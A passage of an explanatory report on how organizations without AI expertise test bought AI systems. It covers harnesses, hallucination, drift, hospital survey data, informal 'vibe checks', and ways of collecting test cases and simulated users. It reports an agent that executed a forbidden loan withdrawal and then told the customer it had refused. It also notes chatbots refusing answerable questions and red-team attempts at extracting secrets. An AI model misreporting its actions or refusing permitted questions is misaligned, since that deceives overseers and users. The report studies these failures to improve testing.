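# Can Organizations Without AI Expertise Detect AI Failures in Their Own Use?

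## What a deployer's trial has to catch

Hospitals, law firms, schools and government offices mostly buy their AI systems from someone else. The company that builds or sells a system is its developer, and the organization that uses it is the deployer. Before relying on a system, a deployer will usually run a trial, which might test it on a few dozen old cases or with a handful of staff for a month. Many deployers employ nobody whose job is to evaluate AI, even if they have excellent doctors, lawyers or caseworkers. Whether a trial by such a non-expert organization can find the failures that the developer's tests missed depends first on what those failures are.

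### The model and the system around it

Developers mostly publish results about a model, the trained program that takes in text or images and produces a response, but staff and customers use a larger system. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, describes the model as the engine and the system as the complete product around it. The system includes the model's instructions, a search over the organization's documents, filters on inputs and outputs, and connected tools such as a booking system or a payments database. Engineers call the code that ties these together a harness. According to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the harness controls how tools appear to the model, what stays in its working text, how errors come back to it, and when it retries or stops. The system also includes the people who type the questions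 and read the answers.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and most benchmarks test the model. Even for the model, a score has limits: NIST, the US standards agency, warns that accuracy on a benchmark's own questions can differ meaningfully from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 research articles, examines how well benchmarks represent what they are meant to measure. If a benchmark represents it poorly, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading.

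A model's performance can also depend on the harness, the software around it. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four models, each small enough for a bank to run on its own machines, as customer-service agents in a simulated bank. They had a manual of conduct rules and tools that could refund fees, cancel loans or move money. Each model handled the same 156 cases in five setups that differed only in the harness. In one setup, the bank's software did the lookups beforehand. In another, the model had to search for the relevant rule instead of being given the whole manual, and in a third, a second copy of the same model reviewed every action before it took effect. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly with the reviewer and 82.1% when it had to search for the rules, which took it from first place among the four to last. For another model, the setup made no detectable difference.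 Pooled over all four models, the best and worst setups were only 4.8 points apart, and the test of whether harnesses affect models differently was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). A buyer therefore cannot tell in advance whether the setup will matter.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) includes a larger gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, which scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. Some of this variation comes from how well the harness is connected to the benchmark. In a comparison that *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. This confound is a bigger problem for scientists than for deployers, because some deployers will end up running a badly connected system.

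The way people use a chatbot can cause more errors than the chatbot makes on its own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and how urgently to seek help. Three chatbots, working alone from the full description, named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group who mostly searched the web or relied on what they already knew. Some of the gap arose because people left out information the chatbot needed, as happened in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. People also often left relevant conditions out of their answers after the chatbot conversation had covered them. At least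 one relevant condition came up in at least 65% of conversations with each chatbot. Neither exam-style questions on the same conditions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these results. The study tested models that are now old (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). Newer ones may get more information from a hesitant user, but a better exam score would not show that they do.

### Three kinds of failure

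A hallucination is output that states something false or unsupported as if it were fact. For example, a shop's chatbot might tell a customer about a 60-day refund policy that the shop has never had. Researchers use the word loosely, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that only 35% of recent papers on the subject define it as confident error. The definition in *LAAF* (2026) leaves out confidence, because a model can sound unsure about a supported claim and sure about a baseless one. It depends instead on whether the input, the retrieved documents or the world supports the statement. This second definition is more useful to a deployer, because a clerk can check a sentence against the refund policy without judging how sure the chatbot sounded.

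Published hallucination rates need the same care. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, the lowest rate in autumn 2026 was 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10 out of 40, or 25%, though it misinforms its user on only 10 of the 100 questions. A test of recall also does not measure how faithfully the model will summarize a patient's letter.

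A distribution shift is a difference between the data a developer used to build and test a system and the data the system receives in use. Imagine a housing office that buys a program to sort incoming letters by urgency. The developer tested it on letters in fluent English, but a third of the office's letters are in Somali. The program runs as designed, yet it misfiles urgent letters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, lists weaker performance in languages that are rare in the training data as a known limit of current systems. In medicine, a well-known example is a commercial model for predicting sepsis.

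When the difference develops after launch, it is called drift. For example, the housing office might redesign its form, or a new benefit might bring in a kind of letter nobody had written before. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list detecting drift among the field's unsolved problems. Practitioners at their workshops also complained about vendors' rapid releases, which change the system even when the letters stay the same.

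The third kind of failure is an unsafe action, a step that an AI agent should not have taken. An agent is a system that can take actions, such as editing records or sending messages, as well as produce text. For example, a bank's manual lets customers withdraw from a loan within 14 days, but the agent miscounts the days and cancels a loan after the deadline. Improper withdrawals were the most common failure in Huyut's simulated bank, with 154 in 3,120 episodes, and no setup eliminated them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that agents leave people less opportunity to step in before harm is done. Results from a chatbot also do not carry over to an agent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do in a chat window.

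One weakness can show up in several of these forms. Singapore AISI's guide gives the example of a model making things up. A model on its own can invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot can invent a refund policy, and an agent can issue the wrong refund.

### What the deployer knows and the developer does not

Developers see little of this local detail. Rao and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that developers do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and reports back. OpenAI acknowledges in *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) that its general tests help it ship better models faster but cannot reveal everything about how a model will perform in a particular business workflow. It wants the customer's own experts to define good output, and wants test cases to come from real situations, with extra cases for rare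 but costly mistakes.

A non-expert organization already knows which errors matter most in its own work. A housing officer, for example, knows that a letter with an eviction date in it cannot wait until Monday, and that a misspelt street name hardly matters. No general benchmark contains that ranking, so the developer would have to ask the organization for it.

Running a test takes more than knowing the right answer. OpenAI recommends a team that mixes experts in the field with technical staff, and an organization without AI expertise can supply only the field experts. Singapore AISI calls human subject experts essential, and says an evaluator must also be able to build representative test data, check the reliability of automated graders (AI models that score another system's output), connect the test to the system's tools, and read through logs. A hospital ward would not normally have these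 skills. What it can do without them is an empirical question, which is easier to answer in parts.

### Three conditions for preventing harm

A trial prevents harm from a given failure only if the failure occurs during the trial, someone recognizes it as a failure, and the organization acts on it. The organization can decline the system, get the vendor to fix it, narrow its use, or add a check that works.

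Suppose that a serious failure has a 60% chance of occurring at some point in the trial, that reviewers recognize it half the time when it does, and that the organization acts effectively on 70% of what they recognize. These figures are illustrative and no study has measured them together. The chance that the trial prevents the harm is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21

Of 100 such failures, 60 occur in the trial, reviewers recognize 30, and the organization stops 21. The other 79 continue into daily use. The three rates can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, because each rate is conditional on the step before it. Improving only one step has a limited effect. With perfect reviewers, the organization would still stop only 42 of the 100 failures. Even an organization that achieved 90% at every step would miss more than a quarter of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73).

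A trial can miss failures because it is too easy, as Huyut's bank shows. In a first pilot, the manual had eleven sections, and customers made a single request and stated how many days had passed since signing. The models handled between 97.3% and 100% of cases correctly in every setup. Huyut then lengthened the manual to forty sections, gave calendar dates instead of day counts, combined requests, and had the customer push back after a refusal. The rates fell to between 87% and 92%. Huyut made these changes together, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them, but many of the remaining errors involved counting days, which the models had not needed to do in the first pilot. A bank that stopped at the first pilot would have launched after seeing almost no errors. A trial can also miss a failure by chance, because the same system may respond differently to the same input on another day.

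People can miss a failure even when the software has recorded it. In 26% of the 287 episodes with a rule violation, two AI judges agreed that the agent's message to the customer denied the action it had executed. Typically the agent processed a late withdrawal and then, when the customer asked for an exception, replied that the period had expired and it could not process the request. A supervisor who read only the conversation would record a correct refusal, because the withdrawal appeared only in the log of executed actions. Huyut treats the 26% as approximate, partly because the customer's scripted plea presupposed a refusal and may have prompted the denial.

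Repetition makes only some failures easier to catch. If a reviewer notices a certain error one time in five, they have a 67% chance of noticing it at least once in five independent appearances. But someone reading transcripts is no more likely to catch a falsely denied withdrawal when there are five of them than when there is one.

There is much less evidence about the last condition. One practitioner at Rao and colleagues' workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly. The remark was about systems already in use, but staff in a trial are in the same position if nobody agreed before it began on what would stop the launch.

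### Kinds of evidence

Four sorts of evidence bear on these conditions, and they answer different questions.

Organizations report in surveys whether they run trials, who reviews the output, and how long it takes. These reports are poor evidence that the checks work, since a respondent whose trial missed a failure may not know it. Workshops have the same limit. Rao and colleagues drew on about 200 outside experts and on staff from more than ten federal agencies, and their findings show what practitioners find difficult but not how often anything goes wrong.

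Controlled studies can show cause. Bean and colleagues assigned participants at random, so they could attribute the gap between chatbot users and the control group to the chatbots rather than to the kind of person who likes using them. But such studies are somewhat artificial. Bean's participants imagined symptoms they did not have, and the bank customers in Huyut's study followed a script. The findings also become dated quickly, as the models tested fall behind those on sale.

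In an audit, someone examines a particular system on its own data or in its own workplace, as specialist firms did for deployers in the pilot behind AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. An audit can establish that the system fails in a particular way in that setting, but it is weaker evidence about systems elsewhere. When specialists do the audit, it also doesn't show whether the deployer's own staff would have found the same faults.

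Incident reports show that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, and often how it happened. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects 487 public disclosures about AI agents and separates demonstrated weaknesses from actual harm. It doesn't count the agents in use, so nobody can compute a failure rate from it. Other incident databases each apply their own criteria, according to research that Rao and colleagues review, and which incidents come to light depends heavily on news coverage. A trial that catches a dangerous fault before launch seldom produces a public incident, so incident collections are biased as evidence about trials and consist largely of failures that got past whatever trial there was.

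The most direct measurement available covers only the middle condition. Researchers plant known errors in a system's output, give the output to the people who would normally review it, and count how many of the errors those reviewers find.

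## How organizations test the AI they buy

Most US hospitals that use AI to make predictions report testing at least some of it. The American Hospital Association asks hospitals every year about their information technology, and its questions about testing cover predictive AI: software that estimates how likely something is, such as a patient developing sepsis or missing an appointment. Hospitals state what share of these models they have evaluated for accuracy and for bias (whether a model makes more mistakes about some groups of patients than others), and what share they monitor after launch. Only evaluation on data from the hospital or its health system counts. Hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 gave these answers:

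| Type of check | At least a few models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Only about 3% of hospitals said they had evaluated none of their models for accuracy, and five times as many didn't know. These figures assume that the "don't know" answers belong to the same total, as they seem to. The survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's IT, typically the chief information officer. Some hospitals that answered "don't know" may run tests that this person never hears about, since hospitals more often hold a special committee (66%) or department heads (60%) accountable for evaluation than IT staff (41%).

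The survey's response rate was 51%. Analysts weight the answers to match the national mix of hospitals by size, ownership and location, but weighting can't correct for any hospitals that ignored the survey because they had no testing to report.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey and found that 46.7% of hospitals applied all three checks to most or all of their models, while 32.6% applied none of them that widely. Its shares for the individual checks are a few points lower than those in the table, probably because it also counted hospitals that run predictive models only outside the patient record system.

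Hospitals that belong to a larger group are far more likely to test most of their AI models than independent hospitals. In 2024, 76% of hospitals in a group had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The gap has widened since 2023, when the figures were 66% and 44%. Hospital size matters less. Of hospitals with more than 400 beds, 74% had evaluated all or most of their models, compared with 65% of those with fewer than 100.

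Part of the gap between grouped and independent hospitals may come from the wording of the question. A hospital in a group can truthfully answer yes if head office tested the model on another hospital's patients. That test may be adequate if the two hospitals treat similar people, but otherwise it could miss the distribution shift that local testing is supposed to find.

### Why the published figures disagree

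News reports often quote lower figures from a study that Paige Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. According to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*, 61% of hospitals evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and 44% evaluated them for bias. Compared with the 82% and 74% for 2024, these figures suggest that hospitals improved greatly in a year.

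Most of the difference comes from how many models a hospital had to evaluate to be counted. The *Health Affairs* study used the 2023 round of the same survey, in which 80% of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated at least a few models for accuracy and 63% had evaluated all or most. For bias, the shares were 73% and 44%. The study's figures, 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, are very close to the "all or most" shares, so they almost certainly count only hospitals that evaluated most or all of their models. A passage from the study quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025) fits this reading, as it refers to hospitals that "systematically evaluated" their models.

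On the stricter measure, testing for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% between the two years, and testing for bias rose from 44% to 57%. Testing did become more common, mainly for bias, but the increase was much smaller than in the headline figures.

The *Health Affairs* study also found that local evaluation was more common among hospitals that had developed their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The researchers explain that building a model and testing one take similar skills. Organizations that only buy AI may therefore lack the skills to test it. Nong says that hospitals with less money tend to buy products off the shelf, and that these may not suit their patients. So the hospitals with the most reason to test on local data seem to be among those least able to do it.

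Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were also more likely to report local evaluation than hospitals that used them to automate billing or follow up outpatients. The researchers suspect that hospitals wrongly think of administrative uses as low-risk.

### What a "yes" can mean

A hospital can report in the survey that it evaluated a model for accuracy on its own data even if its test was unlikely to find a fault. Suppose one hospital runs a sepsis model in the background for six months, hides the alerts from staff, and compares them with what happened to 20,000 patients. At another, a committee spends an hour looking at the model's scores for thirty patients, most of whom were never at risk. Both hospitals can answer yes, but the second would have approved almost any model. The survey has no questions about how many patients a test included, who judged the results, what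 result would have led the hospital to reject the model, or whether the accuracy test came before launch.

In a smaller survey, the Center for Connected Medicine, part of the hospital group UPMC, and the firm KLAS Research asked executives at 27 health systems about testing before launch and the equipment for it. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, writes that 92% test before launch but only 44% have a dedicated data platform or a sandbox (a separate environment for trying software out). Seventeen respondents complained of relying on spreadsheets and other manual workarounds. The percentages are rough, because a single answer moves them by about four points, but the gap between them suggests that many of these tests are improvised. A hospital can still run a decent test without a sandbox, for example by comparing a model's scores with old patient records.

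The evaluation figures from the hospital association's survey are also limited because they cover only predictive AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, against 69% for predictive AI. The most common application of any kind, used by 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note.

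A hospital can't simply test generative AI the way it tests predictive AI. It can check a risk score by waiting to see which patients fall ill, but someone has to compare a drafted note with what the doctor and patient said. Among hospitals using generative AI, 29% had developed some of it in-house, compared with 55% for predictive AI. If hospitals that develop their own AI still test the most, local testing of generative AI is probably less common than the 2024 figures for predictive AI suggest.

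Hospitals that did all three checks on their predictive models were slower to adopt generative AI than hospitals that did only one. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that already used generative AI in 2024 with those planning to start within a year. After adjusting for other differences, they found that hospitals doing all three checks were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be already using it than hospitals doing one. They interpret this as caution among hospitals that routinely test. But hospitals that did no checks were also slower than those doing one, so less testing did not consistently go with earlier adoption.

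### Vibe checks

Surveys count tests without describing them. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) describes how testing is done, based on interviews with 19 people who work on products that use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, and the products included a tool for analyzing legal documents, a system that transcribes clinical conversations, and software for municipal services.

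Almost all the participants built products on models they had bought rather than training their own. They were software engineers, data scientists, researchers and designers, plus two people from marketing, so they had more technical skill than the staff of a school or hospital ward that buys a finished product. Recruitment through professional networks, social media and industry conferences probably also favored people interested in evaluation. A typical buyer is therefore unlikely to test AI better than the participants did.

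Van der Maden and colleagues sorted what they heard into ten practices. Four are ways of running a test: trying the system out informally, collecting feedback from users, working with experts in the field, and scoring automatically. Three concern test design: turning vague goals into criteria, choosing metrics, and trying to make one-off tests reusable. The remaining three are organizational: getting colleagues to agree on what they are measuring, documenting what was done, and arguing for the time and money to test. User feedback was the most common practice (17 of 19) and documentation the least common (6 of 19).

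Twelve participants said they started with what they called vibe checks. They typed in a range of requests, read the responses, and formed an impression of whether the system was any good. Only three could explain clearly what they did. One, who was building an assistant for creative writers, kept a huge spreadsheet, ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the lines aloud, and gave each a mark out of ten. Another, who worked on law enforcement tools, used a first informal session to learn what to look for, then generated a larger batch of responses under different settings and asked users to rate them.

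Teams at large companies can also rely on human impressions. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study by Nahar and colleagues at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Teams there spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms, and 46.5% reported choosing their metrics ad hoc. In an earlier study of people who worked on text generation, 71% trusted manual inspection over automated methods. Most participants in that study were academics, and it predates the current generation of models.

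Van der Maden and colleagues argue that relying on informal checks is a sensible response to the technology, whereas other researchers have treated it as a stopgap until better metrics arrive. A general-purpose model has no test set that matches a particular product, so the team has to invent its own. Responses to the same request vary, and users may legitimately disagree about which ones are good. Familiar scores such as accuracy often fail to match what users experience, and new evaluation tools take so long to learn that teams may not find them worthwhile. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that under these conditions a person's reaction can capture qualities that no available metric measures, and that researchers should help teams make their informal checks more systematic instead of replacing them. Participants called the vibe check a first line of evaluation, and the researchers, who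 don't claim it is enough by itself, want teams to move from there toward written criteria and repeatable tests.

This defense is convincing for some qualities but not others. When a team tests whether a character's dialogue sounds natural, a reader's impression is close to what the team wants to measure. The study's most developed examples are of this kind, from the creative writing assistant and a company that generates stories for teaching math. But an invented refund policy can sound just as natural as a real one. Someone has to look up the policy, and a tester going by feel may see no reason to. One participant, who worked on voice controls for cars, described users who were delighted when the system did something only roughly related to their request, while the engineers watching saw a bug.

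Informal testers also tend to try only the cases they can think of. Participants said they struggled to imagine what users would ask, and some tested only the "happy path", where everything goes as intended. Tests based on impressions are also hard to repeat. If the vendor updates the model in March, a team that kept no record of its January tests can't tell whether the system got worse.

Practitioners keep returning to manual checks, but that is weak evidence that the checks work. They may do so because trying a few prompts is quick and nobody has time for more. Like the surveys, the interviews rely on what people said they did, so they can show that informal testing is widespread but not whether it catches dangerous errors.

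### Results that nobody can use

Even teams that gathered results often could not act on them. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap, and it affected 17 of the 19 participants. Sometimes the result was too vague. A young Black woman found one team's chatbot patronizing, though the team had not. The team accepted the criticism but did not know whether to change the chatbot's tone, persona or response length.

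In other cases the result was precise but the cause was unclear, because a wrong answer can come from the model or from any part of the system around it. One participant said the fault might lie in the combination of six components, so the team had to develop a separate set of tests to find it. Another said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to improve if nobody knows what produced it. The paper advises teams to change one thing at a time and record the effect.

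A buyer usually can't follow that advice, since the vendor controls most of the components. But the buyer's decision is also simpler. A clinic that finds invented medications in its draft notes can refuse the product without knowing whether the model or the instructions caused them. It needs to know the cause only if it wants the vendor to fix the product. In that case, a trace, which is a record of each step the system took, can help the vendor find the fault.

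Some teams described in these interviews had trouble acting on test results, which is a separate problem from diagnosing failures. One participant, who worked on case management software, asked colleagues what they would do if the customer's documents supported only half of the system's answers. The best response was that they would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Another participant described evaluators who reported problems late in development and a team that launched anyway, promising to deal with them later.

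## Choosing the failures to test for and collecting test cases

A team that has not agreed what counts as a failure will struggle to act on a test result. Before the trial, an organization can list what could go wrong, rank the list by harm, write a pass/fail rule for each serious item, and collect cases that might trigger the failures.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot provides a detailed account of organizations doing this work. In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, paired 17 organizations deploying AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The systems tested included a hospital's report summarizer, an airport's customer chatbot and a bank's tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients. Sixteen of the 17 systems were already in use, seven in a limited release.

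The pilot is good evidence about how organizations design tests with expert help. It can't show how many failures the tests caught, because the foundation did not ask to see the results.

### Listing and ranking the failures

Deployers worried most often about inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent output, which was a priority for 15 of the 17 systems. Nine systems had offensive or dangerous content as a priority, and nine had breaches of rules specific to the work, such as those on investment advice. Unfair bias and damage to reputation were each a priority for five systems, and security and leaked data were each a priority for three. The deployers did not have time to test everything they considered important.

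The lists became more useful as they became more specific. Changi General Hospital was concerned about wrong facts and wrong follow-up advice for individual patients. Checkmate, which runs a public service for checking suspicious messages, worried that scammers would trick the service into calling a fraudulent message genuine. At Changi Airport, testers measured how often the chatbot refused questions it should have answered. Deployers can easily leave this failure off their lists because a refusal looks safe.

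Some deployers began with a published catalog of AI risks and rated how much each mattered to them. Others began with what would hurt their organization or the people it served, and looked at official frameworks later, if at all. According to the foundation, starting from a catalog is more reassuring when a regulator is involved. The second approach is often faster, but the deployer may have to justify its choices afterwards.

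A non-expert organization is probably better off starting from its own work, which it knows well. But staff may list only the mistakes that people make and miss those specific to AI. For example, a shop might not think to test whether its AI invents a refund policy, because a clerk wouldn't do that. Once staff have written their own list, a short catalog of AI risks can help fill such gaps. The Starter Kit that the Singapore government released for consultation covers only four: hallucination, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to attack.

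### Writing a pass/fail rule

A good rule lets two people read the same output and reach the same verdict. Suppose the housing office's letter-sorting program also writes a short summary of each letter. The office's list might look like this:

| Failure | Harm | The case fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent letter filed as routine | A family misses a court hearing | The letter gives a court or eviction date within 14 days and the program does not mark it urgent |
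| Somali letter misfiled | The same, for Somali speakers | The Somali version gets a lower priority than the English version |
| Invented detail in the summary | A caseworker acts on a false fact | The summary has a date, name or sum of money that is not in the letter |
| Misspelled street name | A few minutes' delay | (Not worth testing) |

Rules like these need no knowledge of AI. Teams often run into trouble when they replace them with a ready-made score. The pilot report gives the example of a score for the quality of a summary, which may give equal weight to every important fact in the original document. If a colonoscopy report contains ten such facts and the summary gets nine right, it scores 90%. But if the mistake is the number of polyps (growths in the bowel), the summary is useless, because doctors use that number to decide how soon the patient needs another examination. The hospital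 needs a rule that fails any summary with the wrong polyp count.

Scores with the same name can also measure different things. Many testing tools offer a score for "faithfulness", which compares an answer with the documents the system was given. Some versions check whether the documents support everything in the answer, while others check only whether the documents contradict it. Suppose a shop's policy lets customers return unopened goods within 30 days, and its chatbot adds that the shop pays the postage. If the policy does not mention postage, the answer fails the first version and passes the second. A shop that wants to catch invented promises needs the first version, and has to ask the vendor which one it is buying.

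Experts should also agree on the right answers before they see any output. In Bean and colleagues' study of medical chatbots, three doctors wrote the patient scenarios and revised them until they agreed on how urgently each patient needed care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that each patient might have. The researchers also put irrelevant details into every scenario, because real patients have to work out which symptoms matter. A small clinic could not spare seven doctors, but it could ask two to write down their answers separately, discuss any disagreements, and leave out cases they still can't agree on, which would be poor tests of the software.

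Shahul E.S., a co-founder of the testing company Ragas, suggests in the pilot report that teams judge one to three qualities per answer. They can use pass or fail where the boundary is clear, a number where partial credit makes sense, and a ranking where it is easier to say which of two answers is better. Whatever the format, reviewers should write down the reason for each verdict so that others know what to fix.

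Testing each step of a system separately can make a failure easier to trace. Changi General Hospital's system first extracted facts from medical reports and then recommended follow-up based on a standard guideline. The testing firm Softserve initially planned to compare only the final output with an expert's answers. It then added a check of the extracted facts, and another that ran those facts through the guideline's decision tree to see what recommendation they should have led to. Testers could then trace a wrong recommendation to a misread report or a misapplied guideline. This works only if the deployer can see the intermediate steps, and the testers of four systems in the pilot complained that they couldn't see them in enough detail.

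### Collecting the cases

Finding or creating suitable test cases was the hardest part of the pilot. Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble with it, and no more than five reported any other single problem, such as confidentiality or slow connections to the system. Most testers ended up with a few hundred cases. The next section discusses whether that is enough.

Many of the projects took the deployer and the testing firm a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. A 75-hour project with 300 cases averages 15 minutes per case, including planning. Most of the firms already had their own testing software, so an organization without their help would probably need to spend longer or test less.

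Testers used ready-made benchmarks for only five systems, mainly to check general risks such as toxic content or poor security. No public benchmark could test whether a chatbot had correctly answered a question about a company's internal documents, so testers needed cases from elsewhere.

**Past records** are the most natural source of test cases, because they contain the spelling mistakes, missing pages and odd requests that people forget to include when they invent cases. They still take work to prepare. Changi General Hospital had old patient reports, but someone had to add the correct answers before the testers could score the system automatically. An old decision is not always a correct answer, since the caseworker may have been wrong or the rules may have changed. Records also can't cover a new kind of service, because people may ask a chatbot questions they would never put in a letter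 to the council.

Staff who choose records from memory will favor the interesting ones, and a systematic rule avoids this. Journalists at the *Washington Post* used addresses in every US county to test whether six chatbots could write voter guides. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports, among other errors, that ChatGPT listed a US Senate race for an address in Missouri, where no Senate seat was on the ballot. A housing office could take every fiftieth letter from the past year and then add some rare, dangerous ones. It should count failures separately in the two groups, because the added cases would distort any estimate of how often the program fails in normal use.

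**Synthetic cases** are made up by staff or an AI model. They avoid most privacy problems and can cover events that have not happened yet. For a chatbot about road safety, the testing firm Verify AI had a model generate questions from the document the chatbot used for its answers. This method can quickly produce thousands of questions, but they tend to be ones the document answers. Real drivers also ask about things the document leaves out, or ask questions based on a misunderstanding of the law. Generated questions may therefore miss cases where the chatbot has nothing to look up and is more likely to invent an answer.

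An easier method is to change one thing in a real case. The testing firm Resaro took 100 ordinary queries from Tookitaki, whose software helps investigate money laundering, and removed values or introduced numerical and logical errors. A non-expert can do this with a word processor. If the housing office changes the court date in a letter from next year to next week, the letter should become urgent, and nobody has to work out the right answer from scratch. The altered cases still cover only the changes somebody thought of.

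**Deliberate attacks**, which testers call red-teaming, are attempts to make a system misbehave. The testing firm Vulcan tried to get a manufacturer's internal chatbot to reveal trade secrets. At Changi Airport, the firm PRISM Eval used its own software to try thousands of times to get unsafe answers from the chatbot. Attacks like these can expose weaknesses that ordinary use would miss. But a receptionist who spends an afternoon trying to trick a chatbot and fails has learned little about what a determined attacker could do.

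Attacks also don't show how often a failure will occur in normal use. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes a test that NPR ran before the US midterm elections. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, but four produced lists when NPR said the user was in a hurry and kept asking. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to get a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in a sample from late September. That is rare, but it would still come to about 100 in every million conversations. NPR's test showed that the refusals could fail under mild pressure, but it did not measure how many voters had received such a list.

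### Simulated users and real ones

The fourth source of cases is a simulated user, an AI model that plays a customer or patient and holds a whole conversation with the system. The deployer gives the model a character and a goal. At Changi Airport, the firm Guardrails AI worked with airport staff to create profiles of typical travelers, then used a model to generate large numbers of questions those travelers might ask. Simulated users cost much less than volunteers and can run without breaks, but they don't behave enough like people.

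*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, with the same AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at the start, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, where a person would have complained. This made the tasks easier, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. Simulated users also rated the agent more highly. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers, so buying a newer one may not fix the problem.

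The choice of simulator can also change how well an agent appears to perform. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running on the 2024 model GPT-4o and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with one simulator and 75.9% with another.

When Seshadri and colleagues tested the agent with people in the United States, it succeeded only 39% of the time on tasks it had completed 60% of the time with simulated customers. On the hardest tasks, which it had never completed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Some of that increase is probably due to chance, because the researchers identified the hardest tasks from only five attempts at each. Chance is a poor explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%.

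The simulations also failed to reveal a difference between groups of customers. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was nearly 19 percentage points. A shop that tested only with simulated customers would have had one forecast for everybody, which would have been least accurate for the customers the agent served worst.

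The medical study by Bean and colleagues shows how badly a simulated trial can mislead a deployer. After testing members of the public, the researchers repeated the experiment with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real people using the same chatbots. A hospital also could not have used the simulations to find which scenarios would give real people trouble. How well simulated patients did on a scenario had no relationship to how well real people did at naming conditions, and only a weak one at deciding how urgently to seek care. These comparisons are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios.

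Testing the chatbots without any users was also a poor guide to how well people would do with them. Bean and colleagues tested the chatbots on 236 questions from a medical exam benchmark that mentioned the same conditions as their scenarios. In several cases, a chatbot got more than 80% of the exam questions right while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer for the matching scenario.

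The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with real users and current models. More recent work mostly tests models without users. For example, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) evaluates three models' answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes understated how urgent a problem was. These results don't show whether patients would now describe their symptoms fully and follow the advice.

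A clinic that plans to offer a chatbot to patients can run a small version of Bean's experiment. It could give volunteers from the waiting room a written scenario, let them use the chatbot, and ask what they would do next. The clinic should score the volunteer's decision, because a correct reply doesn't help a patient who misreads it. Volunteers with imaginary symptoms may be calmer than sick people, but bad advice won't harm them.

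### Testing the product that people will use

Good test cases can still give the wrong result if the tester runs them through a different version of the system. The pilot's ground rules required the specialists to test the whole application, not just the model inside it. A dispute over chatbots and voting in autumn 2026 shows why this matters.

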